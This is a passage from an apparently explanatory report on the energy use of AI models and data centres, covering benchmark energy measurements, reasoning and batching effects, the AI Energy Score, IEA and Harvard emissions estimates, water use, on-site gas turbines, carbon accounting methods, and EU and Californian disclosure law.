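The main comparison sorted 82 configurations into three groups by the memory the models need and plotted average score against energy within each group. A configuration is on the frontier if no other in its group matches its score with less energy or exceeds its score with the same energy. Of the 82, 21 were on the frontier. The rest used a median of 2.6 to 4.8 times the energy of an alternative that scored at least as well, depending on the group.

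Models of similar size can differ widely in energy use. IBM's Granite-4.2-30b, with reasoning on, scored 77.6 and used an average of 1,307 Wh per benchmark across the seven. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with reasoning off, scored 79.5 and averaged 49 Wh. That is roughly 3.4 Wh per question for Granite and 0.13 Wh for Gemma. Gemma scored slightly higher with about a twenty-seventh of the energy, so Granite with reasoning on is far from the frontier.

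The models' sizes, 30 billion and 26 billion parameters, don't predict this gap. Part of it comes from reasoning, which makes a model write much more text. Design also matters. Gemma is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (about 4 billion here), while Granite uses all of them. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two Qwen models that differ in the same way. The one that uses all its 32 billion parameters needed 3.6 times as much energy per token as the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

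Token counts are a poor substitute for energy measurements, though they would be convenient because customers pay by the token. When Yang and Armour ranked configurations by the number of tokens generated, 18 to 24 percent of pairs were in the wrong order for energy use. Two Gemma models that generated nearly the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy use.

Yang and Armour want developers to publish measured energy beside benchmark scores, and their own costs suggest this would be cheap. The whole project, including discarded runs, used 1.34 MWh, or about $268 of electricity, though frontier models would use more. The study's main limitation is that it covers no closed models and none above 400 billion parameters, so it can't show how far Claude, Gemini or GPT are from the frontier.

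### How much energy reasoning adds

The thirtyfold figure for reasoning that Ebert and colleagues quote comes from the December 2025 round of the AI Energy Score, which tested 40 open models (Fortune, 2025). Other researchers have found much smaller increases. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports measurements of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on a server with two Nvidia Blackwell chips.

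| Source | Comparison | Energy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune, on the AI Energy Score | Models with reasoning against models without it or with it off, on the same 1,000 prompts | 30 times |
| Chung and colleagues | Problem-solving with reasoning against ordinary conversation without it | 25 times |
| Bahi | Reasoning answer against short chat answer | 14 times |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Modelled queries 15 times longer than usual against typical ones | 13 times |
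| Yang and Armour | Same model and same benchmarks, reasoning on or off | 3.7 times |
| Luo and colleagues | Same model and same mathematics problems, reasoning on or off | 1.2 to 1.8 times |

The small ratios come from giving hard questions to the same model with reasoning on and off. Even with reasoning off, the model that Luo and colleagues tested wrote about 6,000 tokens for each competition mathematics problem, so turning reasoning on added only 75 percent. In ordinary conversation, a model without reasoning usually stops after a few hundred tokens, so reasoning can increase the total by a much larger factor. The thirtyfold figure is a fair average for the models and prompts in the test that produced it, but switching on reasoning does not always multiply a model's energy use by 30.

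Long answers also use more energy per token. Chung and colleagues found that one Qwen model used 0.151 joules per token in conversation and 0.312 in problem-solving (a watt-hour is 3,600 joules). Each long answer occupies more of the chip's memory, so the chip can work on fewer requests at once.

The extra energy doesn't always produce a better answer. In Yang and Armour's tests, reasoning raised the average score by a median of 4.5 points, but it lowered the score for 8 of the 44 pairs. One reason was the limit they set on answer length. With reasoning on, 17 percent of answers hit the limit, compared with 3 percent with it off, and an answer cut off by the limit usually counted as wrong.

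Raising the answer-length limit for four models increased their scores on the hardest mathematics and coding tests by 6 to 25 points, but energy use rose to between 1.1 and 6.1 times its previous level. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from last of the four in mathematics to first. Developers should therefore publish the limit with any energy figure, because they could make a model look more efficient by cutting its answers short.

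### Busy servers and different hardware

The energy used for the same answer also depends on how busy the server is. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, but one read can serve many requests if the chip processes them together. The number of requests it processes at once is the batch size.

Yang and Armour reran seven configurations with a batch size of one. Energy per token rose 6.6-fold on average, because the chips generated text eleven times more slowly while their power draw fell by only about a third. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five.

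In Yang and Armour's tests, the energy penalty at low load ranged from 2.9-fold to 18.5-fold across models, so testers cannot correct for it with one number. Two models that use equal energy on a busy server could therefore differ about sixfold in a test that sends one request at a time.

Hardware affects comparisons less. When Yang and Armour ran the same configurations on four platforms, total energy ranged from about half to about twice that of the reference machine, but the order of the models barely changed. The correlation between rankings was 0.99, where 1 would mean an identical order. The choice of chips may not matter much if all the models in a test run on the same ones.

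The choice of chip matters a great deal if each developer measures energy use on its own hardware. Chung and colleagues compared the H100 chip with its successor, the B200, at equal response speeds. The B200 used less energy in 88 percent of the language-model comparisons, and the median saving across all of them was 35 percent. A developer could therefore report a large improvement by buying new chips, without changing the model. The saving would still benefit the climate, but a reader might credit it to the model.

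The choice of which components to count can reverse an energy comparison. Nvidia's GB10, a small desktop machine, used 39 percent less energy than a workstation card when Yang and Armour counted only its graphics processor. It used 3 percent more when they also counted the rest of its chip package, including memory, which the workstation card's reading already covered.

### Agents

Agents are harder to measure than chatbots because they stop between calls to the model to run programs or read files. Luo and colleagues gave their Qwen model 50 repair jobs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, one at a time. They metered the whole server, which used an average of 830 Wh (2,989 kJ) per job. The two Blackwell chips together drew about 800 watts while the model was writing and 150 watts while it waited for a tool, but the server's ordinary processors kept working during the wait.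 Across all the kinds of work they tested, readings from the Blackwell chips alone would have missed 41 to 45 percent of the energy.

The agent used 63 times as much energy per token written as the same server did when handling a busy stream of chats. Most of that gap has little to do with agents, since a mathematics problem that ran alone, without tools, used 32 times as much energy per token as the busy chats. The agent's growing context and its waits for tools account for a further factor of about two. A commercial provider can process other customers' requests while one agent waits, so a ratio of 63 is probably close to a worst case.

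In *Long Live the Librarian!*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a Qwen model of the same size on the same benchmark and measured only 16 Wh per job. The two measurements differ 52-fold, though both are careful. Cho's team used a more powerful data-centre chip and a more compact number format, and their agent wrote about a third as much text. They also counted only the energy the chip used above its idle level during calls to the model.

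| Source | Work | What the figure counts | Energy per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Code repair, mixture-of-experts model | Accelerator during model calls, minus idle power | 2.9 Wh |
| Cho and colleagues | Code repair, 27 billion parameters | Accelerator during model calls, minus idle power | 16 Wh |
| Bahi | Coding task on a commercial service | Calculated from tokens | 150 Wh |
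| Luo and colleagues | Code repair, 27 billion parameters | Whole server for the whole job | 830 Wh |

Measurements from another field fall in the middle of that range. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), agents running on a small local machine used 17 to 98 Wh per run, depending on the kind of job. The machine's power draw stayed nearly constant, so energy use depended almost entirely on how long the job took.

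Commercial coding agents could be anywhere in the table, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how much energy it takes to reread text. An agent rereads its growing context at every step, and the server caches most of that text so the model doesn't have to process it from scratch. One analysis in *TokWatt* assumes that writing a token takes 5 times as much energy as reading a new one and 50 times as much as rereading a cached one. Cho and colleagues measured ratios of about 100 and 1,700 for their 27-billion-parameter model.

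For the tokens that Cho and colleagues recorded in a typical job, cached input accounts for about 60 percent of the energy under the assumed ratios but less than 10 percent under the measured ones. The measured ratios may be too high for a commercial service, because generating output is especially inefficient when a chip handles one request at a time. A developer could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing separate energy figures for new input, cached input and output.

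### The AI Energy Score

The AI Energy Score is the best-known attempt at a standard test of models' energy use. It covers ten tasks, such as generating text, summarising and recognising speech. Each model handles the same 1,000 queries ten times on H100 chips, and the project publishes the average energy per 1,000 queries. Anyone with the right hardware can repeat the test on an open model, which makes the results much easier to check than a company's statement about its own service.

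However, the test uses a batch size of one, which raises the figures above those of a busy service and could change how the models rank. The score counts only the accelerators' energy, which lowers the figures. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, which the project advises users to check separately.

The project assigns stars by dividing the range of energy use in each group of models into five bands, so a model's rating depends on which other models took part. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, Microsoft's phi-4 has one star for 28.74 Wh per 1,000 queries, dated February 2025, while Gemma-3-4b-pt has four stars for 34.39 Wh, dated December. A buyer who looked only at the stars would therefore choose the model that used more energy. The project's method is to recalculate old ratings at every update, but phi-4's seems to have stayed the same.

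Other public rankings avoid some of these problems. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced a new version of a leaderboard from the group behind Chung and colleagues' study. It includes reasoning tasks and B200 chips, and the group tests models under loads like those of a real service. The French government's compar:IA site ranks models by users' preferences in blind comparisons. It lists average energy per 1,000 tokens beside the preference score, as shown in compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* (2026). That is close to what supporters of joint reporting want, but a model that uses twice as many tokens to answer the same question looks no worse on energy per token.

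Researchers have not settled on one method either. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reviews 123 studies of ways to save energy when running language models. Of these, 63 do not name the tool used to measure energy, and only six used an external power meter. MLPerf, the industry's main test of AI hardware speed, makes energy measurement optional, and the IEEE's P7100 standard is still in development. A law that only required developers to report "energy per query" would let each choose its own batch size, measurement boundary and test questions.

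### Testing a closed model

Outsiders can't run the AI Energy Score test on Claude or GPT because they don't have the models. AI Energy Score's *Submission Portal* lets developers run the test in their own data centres with the project's software and upload the logs. They must also declare that the logs are accurate and unaltered, and that the run reflects the model they sell. The project may then publish the energy figures without revealing the model's configuration.

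Some of the rules suit frontier models badly. The test accepts only H100s, so Google would have to set up Gemini on chips other than its own. The software loads models through Hugging Face's libraries, so a developer would have to adapt a closed model to them. Text models must use a 16-bit number format, but the project also asks for the settings used in production. A company that serves its model in 8 bits might be unable to meet both requirements. Yang and Armour found that 8-bit versions use about a quarter less energy with almost no change in score, so the choice of format would noticeably affect the result.

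The bigger weakness is that the developer's declaration is the main safeguard. A false declaration could embarrass a company, but outsiders would have trouble detecting one, or spotting an honest mistake such as a sensor that missed part of the server.

A better test for a system card would use the benchmarks already in it. The developer would run them on the hardware that serves its customers, at a normal load, and measure the energy used by whole servers. It would publish the energy per question beside each score, along with the batch size and the answer limit. When Yang and Armour repeated the same benchmark, energy use typically varied by 7 percent, so a test under fixed conditions could probably detect a difference of 20 or 30 percent between two models. The published averages for chatbots are too inconsistent to detect a difference that small, since even the five closest estimates in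 *TokWatt* differ by a factor of 1.8.

An independent auditor could check such a test without receiving the model. The auditor would need the power readings, server logs and answers from the metered run, and would then send the same questions through the public service. If the public version wrote much longer answers or scored differently, the developer probably metered a different model or used different settings. The auditor would also need access to the data centre to confirm that the meters covered every machine used, which only the cloud company can grant if the developer rents its servers.

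## The electricity, water and emissions of AI data centres in total

Researchers lack figures for how many tasks AI services handle, so they estimate AI's total electricity use by counting servers or buildings. Because both methods cover data centres as a whole, researchers must estimate AI's share separately.

### World totals

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, produces the most widely used world figures. According to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485,000 gigawatt-hours, of electricity in 2025. That was roughly 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and an average draw of about 55 gigawatts (GW). The total grew by 17 percent that year. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts the growth in world electricity demand at 3 percent.

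To estimate AI's share, IEA (2026) separates out "AI-focused" data centres, which hold large numbers of accelerators. Their electricity consumption rose by 50 percent in 2025, and the agency expects it to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh. That implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025, a little under a third of the total. Because the category covers whole buildings, it leaves out AI that runs in ordinary data centres and may include other work done in AI-focused ones.

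| | 2024 | 2025 | 2030, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 415 TWh | 485 TWh | 950 to 1,000 TWh |
| AI-focused data centres (2024 and 2025 derived) | about 100 TWh | about 150 TWh | about 465 TWh |
| Emissions from all data centres (derived) | | about 175 million tonnes | about 300 million tonnes |

The IEA's forecasts have held up so far. In April 2025, it projected that data centre electricity consumption would more than double by 2030 in its central case and triple in its fastest case. Growth in 2025 matched the central case, and the agency's 2026 report kept the 2030 projection of about 950 TWh. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, puts the figure at about 1,000 TWh.

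The agreement mainly shows that the industry shipped about as many servers as the IEA expected. The agency's model works from server shipments, and none of the four largest cloud companies had reported its 2025 electricity use when the IEA made its estimate. For 2024 the agency had company reports, which totalled 110 TWh for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but it had to infer Amazon's electricity use from the company's water figures.

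Emissions should grow more slowly than electricity use. According to Kitson, the Outlook forecasts that emissions will rise 70 percent by 2030 while electricity use doubles, so each kilowatt-hour would produce about 15 percent less carbon than now. The tonnages in the table are rougher. The IEA's earlier report projects that emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million today, and the table applies the 70 percent rise to that. Even the 2035 figure would be only about 2 percent of emissions from the world's power stations.

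The electricity mix for data centres varies widely by region. Worldwide, they currently get 30 percent of their electricity from coal, 27 percent from renewables, 26 percent from gas and 15 percent from nuclear, according to *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy* (St. John, 2026). The IEA expects that by 2030 gas will supply around 60 percent of the electricity for American data centres, coal will supply nearly half for Chinese AI data centres, and renewables will supply about 70 percent in the European Union.

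AI's indirect effects could be larger than any of these totals, in either direction. The IEA estimates that proven uses of AI, such as tuning industrial processes, could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035 if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting them. That is about 3 percent of the energy the world's consumers use, and nearly four times what data centres are likely to use in 2030. But the agency estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035, which could cancel the whole saving. Both estimates come from models.

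### The largest American data centres

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated in 2024 that American data centres used about 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. It projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, a wide range that reflects how little information planners had.

*Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) describes a newer but narrower estimate, which a Harvard-led team published in *Nature Sustainability* on 16 November 2026. The team combined available data with modelling for 403 of the largest sites between May 2024 and April 2025. They estimated that the sites used 82 TWh, more than half of it from fossil fuels, and caused 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Francesca Dominici, the senior author, said this was two to three times what earlier studies had found.

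The team had to work out the sites' locations from satellite images, according to Focal News' *Harvard-led study finds largest U.S. data centers emit as much carbon* (2026). Virginia, Iowa and Ohio accounted for about half of the emissions. Several outside experts told Borenstein and McDermott that modelling was reasonable because companies disclose so little.

The climate newsletter Heated gives a higher total, 31 million tonnes, possibly because of a unit error. American news reports often use the short ton, which is about 0.907 metric tonnes, and 25.7 million tonnes is 28.3 million short tons. Mistaking 28.3 million for metric tonnes and converting it to short tons again would give 31.2 million. Both totals are physically plausible, since 25.7 million tonnes implies 0.31 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and 31 million implies 0.38 kg. The lower total is safer to use because two separate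 news accounts give it.

Heated calls the study a "massive undercount", mostly because the researchers had to leave out 272 possible sites. If all of these exist and are as large as the study's average site, total emissions would be about 43 million tonnes, though some may be smaller or not yet running. The study also leaves out the many data centres too small to qualify. Its total of 82 TWh is less than half of the Berkeley total for 2023. At the same carbon intensity, emissions for the Berkeley total would be about 55 million tonnes.

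The study's timing probably matters more than either gap. The average site in the study drew about 23 MW, whereas companies now plan AI campuses of a gigawatt or more. A one-gigawatt campus running at full power would use as much electricity as about 43 of those sites. The study period ended before most of that construction, so the estimate is best used as a baseline for measuring the AI boom. The study also covers everything the buildings do, so it can't show how much of the 25.7 million tonnes AI caused.

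### OpenAI's projected emissions

The only large estimate for a single AI developer comes from campaigners. On 3 December 2026, the research and advocacy group Leitmotiv and the environmental lawyers ClientEarth filed a complaint about OpenAI with independent experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council. Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026) puts the additional emissions from OpenAI's activities at 115.78 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent between 2026 and 2030. Reports of 127 million tons almost certainly refer to the same estimate, because 115.78 million tonnes is 127.6 million short tons.

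Leitmotiv compares this with the annual emissions of Norway and Ireland combined, but the OpenAI figure covers five years. On average, OpenAI would emit about 23 million tonnes a year, a fifth of what the two countries emit together. That is still a lot for one company, and almost as much as Harvard's figure for the 403 American sites.

Leitmotiv set out its method in the complaint, not the announcement. A rough check suggests the result depends mostly on how much OpenAI builds. At the carbon intensity in the Harvard study, 23 million tonnes a year corresponds to about 74 TWh a year, or an average draw of 8.4 GW over the five years. If Leitmotiv also counted the manufacture of chips and buildings, the electricity would be less. The IEA notes that leading AI companies are each trying to secure tens of gigawatts, so 8.4 GW is possible if OpenAI's plans succeed but much too high if they stall.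 Leitmotiv's figure would also make OpenAI responsible for nearly a tenth of the data-centre emissions the IEA forecasts for the period.

OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing its current electricity use and the capacity it has under contract. In August, before the complaint, a spokesperson told Raimonde and Maxwell that the company had a sustainability steering committee, and pointed to a promise to minimise water use and protect ecosystems around its Stargate data centres. Neither statement includes a figure for emissions.

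The complaint asks the UN experts to clarify OpenAI's climate responsibilities and what information it owes the public. If the experts take it up, they would send the company an "allegation letter" requesting answers, but they can't order it to reply or to cut emissions. Nowak and van Veen (2026), in *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*, describe the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights as binding on corporations. This overstates their force, because the principles are not a treaty and companies break no law merely by ignoring them. The two campaigners' claim that a favourable opinion could support later lawsuits is more realistic.

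### Water

Data centres can evaporate roughly as much water on site as the power stations that supply them consume. If the 403 sites in the Harvard study evaporated water at Google's average rate of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing and had a PUE of 1.2, they would evaporate about 79 million cubic metres a year. At the Texas rate that Morrison and colleagues used, 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour, the power stations would consume another 106 million. These rates are not national averages, so the total of 185 million cubic metres is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

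In a year, the 403 sites and their power stations use little more water than American public water systems withdraw in a day, which is roughly 150 million cubic metres. That is a small amount nationally, so national totals give only weak support to the claim that AI is draining America's water.

Local water use can look very different from the totals. A well-documented example is The Dalles, a small city in Oregon where Google runs data centres. In 2021 the city sued a newspaper, *The Oregonian*, to keep Google's water use confidential as a trade secret. It gave up the following year and released the records, which showed that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of all the water the city consumed and that their use had nearly tripled in five years. Company-wide totals, national totals and figures for water per prompt would not have revealed this.

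A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a company emits it, but a litre of water matters far more in a dry basin in August than beside a large river in winter. The amount drawn on the hottest day also matters, because a town has to size its pumps and treatment works for that day. A site that averages one million litres a day might need three million during a heatwave, when farms and households also need the most. An annual total for the site would not show this peak, and neither would a total that included the power stations' water, which may come from another state.

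### Gas turbines on site

Some developers don't want to wait years for a grid connection, so they install gas turbines beside their data centres. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power to serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It calculates that a site running on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, because AI workloads rise and fall quickly.

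If the plants run at 60 percent of capacity on average and emit 0.45 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, 15 to 27 GW of capacity would emit about 35 to 64 million tonnes a year. That is more than Harvard's estimate for all 403 large sites.

Other forecasts are much higher. The Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit that Raimonde and Maxwell cite, calculated that new gas plants for American data centres could soon cause as much climate pollution as Australia, which emits roughly 440 million tonnes a year. That is more than the IEA expects from all the world's data centres in 2035, so the two forecasts can hardly both be right. The most likely explanation is that the nonprofit counts planned plants, while the IEA expects many of them never to open. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of American on-site gas projects have begun clearing land or building.

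*Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers* (Feldscher, 2026), a news article from Harvard's school of public health, also mentions hundreds of millions of tons, but "in the years to come", so the figure is not an annual rate. *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026) reports that Microsoft has signed a deal with Chevron for a gas plant in Texas to supply data centres, and that Amazon is planning the largest fossil-fuel power plant ever built in the United States.

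Burning gas also produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Equipment on the exhaust can remove most of them without changing the carbon emissions, so two sites with identical carbon reports may affect people nearby very differently. Air permits normally cover this pollution, but some of the turbines at xAI's Colossus data centres near Memphis, the subject of the NAACP's lawsuit, lacked them in August. Anthropic pays billions of dollars to use computers there. Its spokesperson told Raimonde and Maxwell that the company was talking to residents and officials in the city.

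Ownership of the turbines affects where their emissions appear in company accounts, but not the pollution that people downwind breathe. If the data centre's operator owns the turbines, the emissions are Scope 1, and the operator can't offset them with clean-power certificates. If a separate firm owns the turbines and sells the electricity to the operator, the emissions are Scope 2 for the operator.

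### Two carbon figures for the same electricity

Companies that follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used voluntary standard, report both a location-based and a market-based emissions total for the electricity they buy. In the market-based total they can count renewable energy certificates, each showing that a generator produced one megawatt-hour of clean power.

Heatmap's *The Obscure Philosophical Battle That Could Reshape the Clean Energy Economy* explains why many specialists dislike the market-based method. The method treats all certificates as equal, although some reduce emissions much more than others. A certificate from an old wind farm changes little, because the farm would run anyway. A long-term contract can help a new project get financing. A new solar farm in Wyoming, where the grid relies on coal, displaces more carbon than one in California, where solar power is already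 plentiful at midday.

The protocol's working group drafted stricter rules in 2025. Certificates would have to come from the company's own grid region and match its electricity use hour by hour. Google is the strongest corporate supporter of these rules. Meta and Amazon want a different method, in which a company estimates the emissions its clean-power purchases prevented and subtracts them from its total.

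The example below uses illustrative values to show how much the results can differ. The data centre uses 100 GWh a year on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, and its owner buys certificates for 100 GWh of solar power.

| Method | Reported emissions |
|---|---|
| Location-based | 40,000 tonnes |
| Market-based, existing rules | 0 |
| Hourly matching, if the solar power coincides with 35 GWh of consumption | 26,000 tonnes |
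| Prevented emissions, solar farm on a solar-rich grid (0.2 kg displaced per kWh) | 20,000 tonnes |
| Prevented emissions, solar farm on a coal-heavy grid (0.8 kg displaced per kWh) | −40,000 tonnes |

As the last row shows, Meta and Amazon's approach rewards building solar farms where they reduce emissions the most, but it could also let a company with a growing data centre report negative emissions from its electricity unless the rules set a floor at zero. The calculation also depends on what would have happened without the purchase, which nobody can observe.

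Hourly matching is easier to verify, but WattTime, a nonprofit that analyses electricity data, found that the draft might increase emissions if companies responded to the extra cost by cutting their purchases of clean power. Supporters reply that a claim to run on 100 percent clean power ought to be hard to make. The draft exempts smaller companies and some existing contracts. Heatmap did not expect final rules before the end of 2027.

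The dispute affects a large share of AI's reported footprint. The IEA calculates that renewable contracts signed by data-centre companies equal almost half of the sector's electricity consumption. Under the existing rules, companies could count that electricity as carbon-free in market-based reports once the projects are running. Michael Gillenwater, who runs the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, a nonprofit that trains carbon accountants, would keep the location-based inventory separate and let companies describe their clean-power purchases in another statement. This seems the best choice for AI disclosures, because readers could see the emissions from the electricity used and companies could still take credit for the clean power they bought.

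### What nobody reports

Without metered totals, published figures differ widely. Borenstein and McDermott cite a campaign group's finding that the biggest technology companies' electricity use rose by 240 percent between 2022 and 2025. The IEA found that electricity use at four of them grew by 20 percent in 2024. If both figures were true of the same companies, their use would have had to almost triple over the other two years combined.

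Most of the missing information concerns buildings and companies:

| Missing figure | Level of reporting that would supply it |
|---|---|
| Number of large data centres, and the electricity each one uses | Facility |
| Water use at each site, by month and on the peak day | Facility |
| Running hours, fuel and air pollution of on-site turbines | Facility |
| AI's share of a cloud company's electricity | Company, with AI listed separately |
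| Electricity used on a developer's behalf in rented data centres | Company, including Scope 3 |
| Split between training, other research and serving users | Company, by type of work |
| Consumption of one model | Model |

The lack of data on how AI electricity use divides by type of work may be the most important gap for forecasting. The IEA calculated that ten billion AI queries a day, about as many as the world's daily internet searches, would use around 3.6 TWh a year, even at a high estimate of 1 Wh each. That is less than 1 percent of data centres' current electricity use, and far less than companies are planning capacity for. The rest of the planned capacity must be for training, video, agents or business uses that published figures don't yet cover, but no company that has published its energy per query has also said how it will divide its capacity between types of work.

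The same IEA report states that AI's energy use has "already shifted decisively from training to inference", but the agency has no breakdown of electricity use from the companies to confirm this. Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that OpenAI still spent most of its computing budget on research and development in 2024. Companies would answer the question if they reported each year how much electricity they used to develop models and how much to serve them.

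## What the law requires and what courts allow

Few developers publish energy figures voluntarily, so what the public learns depends largely on what lawmakers can require. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to record how much energy a general-purpose model uses, and a California law requires large firms to report their emissions every year. Neither law gives the public an energy figure for a frontier model, because the European figure is confidential and the Californian reports can leave out emissions from most of the computing that a developer rents.

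### The energy item in the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, to keep technical documentation. *Annex XI* lists what the documentation must contain "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", including the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". If the provider doesn't know the consumption, it may base the figure on the computing resources used. The annex also covers the number of operations in training and the training time, but not water use, carbon emissions or the location of the data centre.

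The duty applies to any model a company puts on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The annex doesn't explain how to measure energy. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, fill in some of the detail. They led the group that drafted the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code, and the chapter includes a form that providers can use to meet the duty. Four entries on the form bear on energy:

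| Entry | What the AI Office can request | What national authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures, or "N/A" | The same |
| Training computation | Operations, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude only |
| Training time | Calendar days, and days of use for each type of chip | A range, such as one to three months |
| Computation for inference | Operations for a task that the provider describes | The same |

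Providers may enter "N/A" for training energy if a computing or hardware supplier has withheld critical information, but they must state what kind of information they lack. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argues that this exemption contradicts the AI Act's binding text and makes the reporting duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

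Lagodinsky's argument is stronger, because the Act provides for an estimate when consumption is unknown, and a provider can nearly always make one. One sample entry on the form is 200,000 H100 chip-days, or 4.8 million chip-hours. At the 1.4 kW per chip used in the earlier training example, that comes to about 6.7 GWh. The form accepts chip-days to one significant figure, so rounding alone could put the answer anywhere from 5.0 to 8.4 GWh, but that range is still far more informative than "N/A".

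The AI Office could make the same calculation from the chip-days. A national authority would have much less precise information, since a figure given to an order of magnitude leaves roughly a tenfold range.

Lagodinsky took his complaint to the Commission, which replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. He then went to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. She opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026). She asked the Commission to address the energy question directly and to justify its view that it can't assess individual parts of the code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). Her findings aren't binding, though they can embarrass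 the Commission.

### Whether the Act covers inference

Ebert and colleagues read the energy item as covering only development, but a footnote in Oliver and Bommasani's form counts both training and inference in a model's energy consumption.

The text allows both readings. The sentence above the energy item introduces information about the elements of the model as well as its development, and the first item on the list concerns how customers integrate the finished model into their own systems, so the list isn't limited to development. But a provider writes the documentation before the model goes on sale, when nobody knows how much people will use it.

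The broader reading adds little in practice, because the form requires providers to report the number of operations used for inference instead of the energy. For example, a provider might report the operations needed to generate 100,000 tokens on 64 chips of a named type. Oliver and Bommasani justify this choice by noting that energy use during inference depends on more than the model. They are right, but the omitted factors have a large effect. Yang and Armour's tests showed that a server handling one request at a time uses several times as much energy per token as one that processes requests in batches, although the number of operations hardly changes.

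### Who sees the European figures

Providers keep the form themselves rather than filing it. The AI Office can request the items it strictly needs for a stated purpose, for itself or for a national authority, and officials must keep those items confidential. A provider could therefore record the energy figure correctly for every model without any official reading it.

Business customers don't receive the energy figure either. The European Commission's *Annex 12* lists what providers must tell companies that build products on their models, including the architecture, the number of parameters and the licence. It doesn't include energy, and the code's form marks its energy entries as not intended for these companies. The Act therefore doesn't entitle a firm to the figure, even if the firm needs it for its own carbon accounts. The code does encourage signatories to consider publishing some of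 their documentation.

Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a Commission study meant to produce a method for measuring energy in both training and inference, and possibly an energy and emissions label. The Act allows the Commission to set measurement methods through secondary legislation called a delegated act, so it could define the boundary and the unit without amending the law. However, MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission has no legal basis in the Act for a label.

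The Commission has requested technical standards on energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, but the standards bodies have not delivered them, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The detailed documentation requirements therefore remain undefined. Until they are defined, two providers could both comply even if one counts only the energy used by chips in the final training run and the other includes buildings and failed experiments.

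The 2026 amendments to the Act began as a European Commission proposal, which the Commission presented as a response to difficulties companies had reported during 2025. The proposal's main purpose was to postpone duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, and it did not change the energy item in Annex XI.

### Europe's data-centre reports

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW to report every year to a European database on their energy and water use, reused heat and renewable power, among other things. A site drawing 500 kW all year uses about 4.4 GWh, so the threshold includes sites far smaller than those that train frontier models.

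The reports do not list AI separately, and the database publishes only aggregates. The reports also cover only data centres in the EU. If a company trains a model in Texas and serves Europeans from Ireland, the directive covers the Irish building but not the Texan one, while the AI Act covers the training energy in both places. Even an official with access to both sets of records could not match them, because neither identifies which model ran in which building. Enlit World reports that the Commission is also working on a rating scheme for data centres.

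### California's emissions law

California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act (SB 253), signed in October 2023, requires US companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives an estimate of about 1,971 covered companies. Unlike the European documentation, the reports are meant for the public. The first ones, covering Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions for the previous financial year, were due on 10 November 2026.

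Companies could easily meet the first deadline without publishing any figures. WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the regulation, explains that companies already collecting the data by 5 December 2024 could submit an existing report or fill in the state's template. A company that neither had the data nor was collecting it by that date could instead send a statement on its letterhead saying so. If the same was true of Anthropic and OpenAI, that statement would have been enough for this year.

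The regulation applies its revenue test to each legal entity, so a project company that owns a single data centre and earns less than $1 billion might not have to report in its own name, although a parent company's report may include its emissions.

### How rented computing ends up in Scope 3

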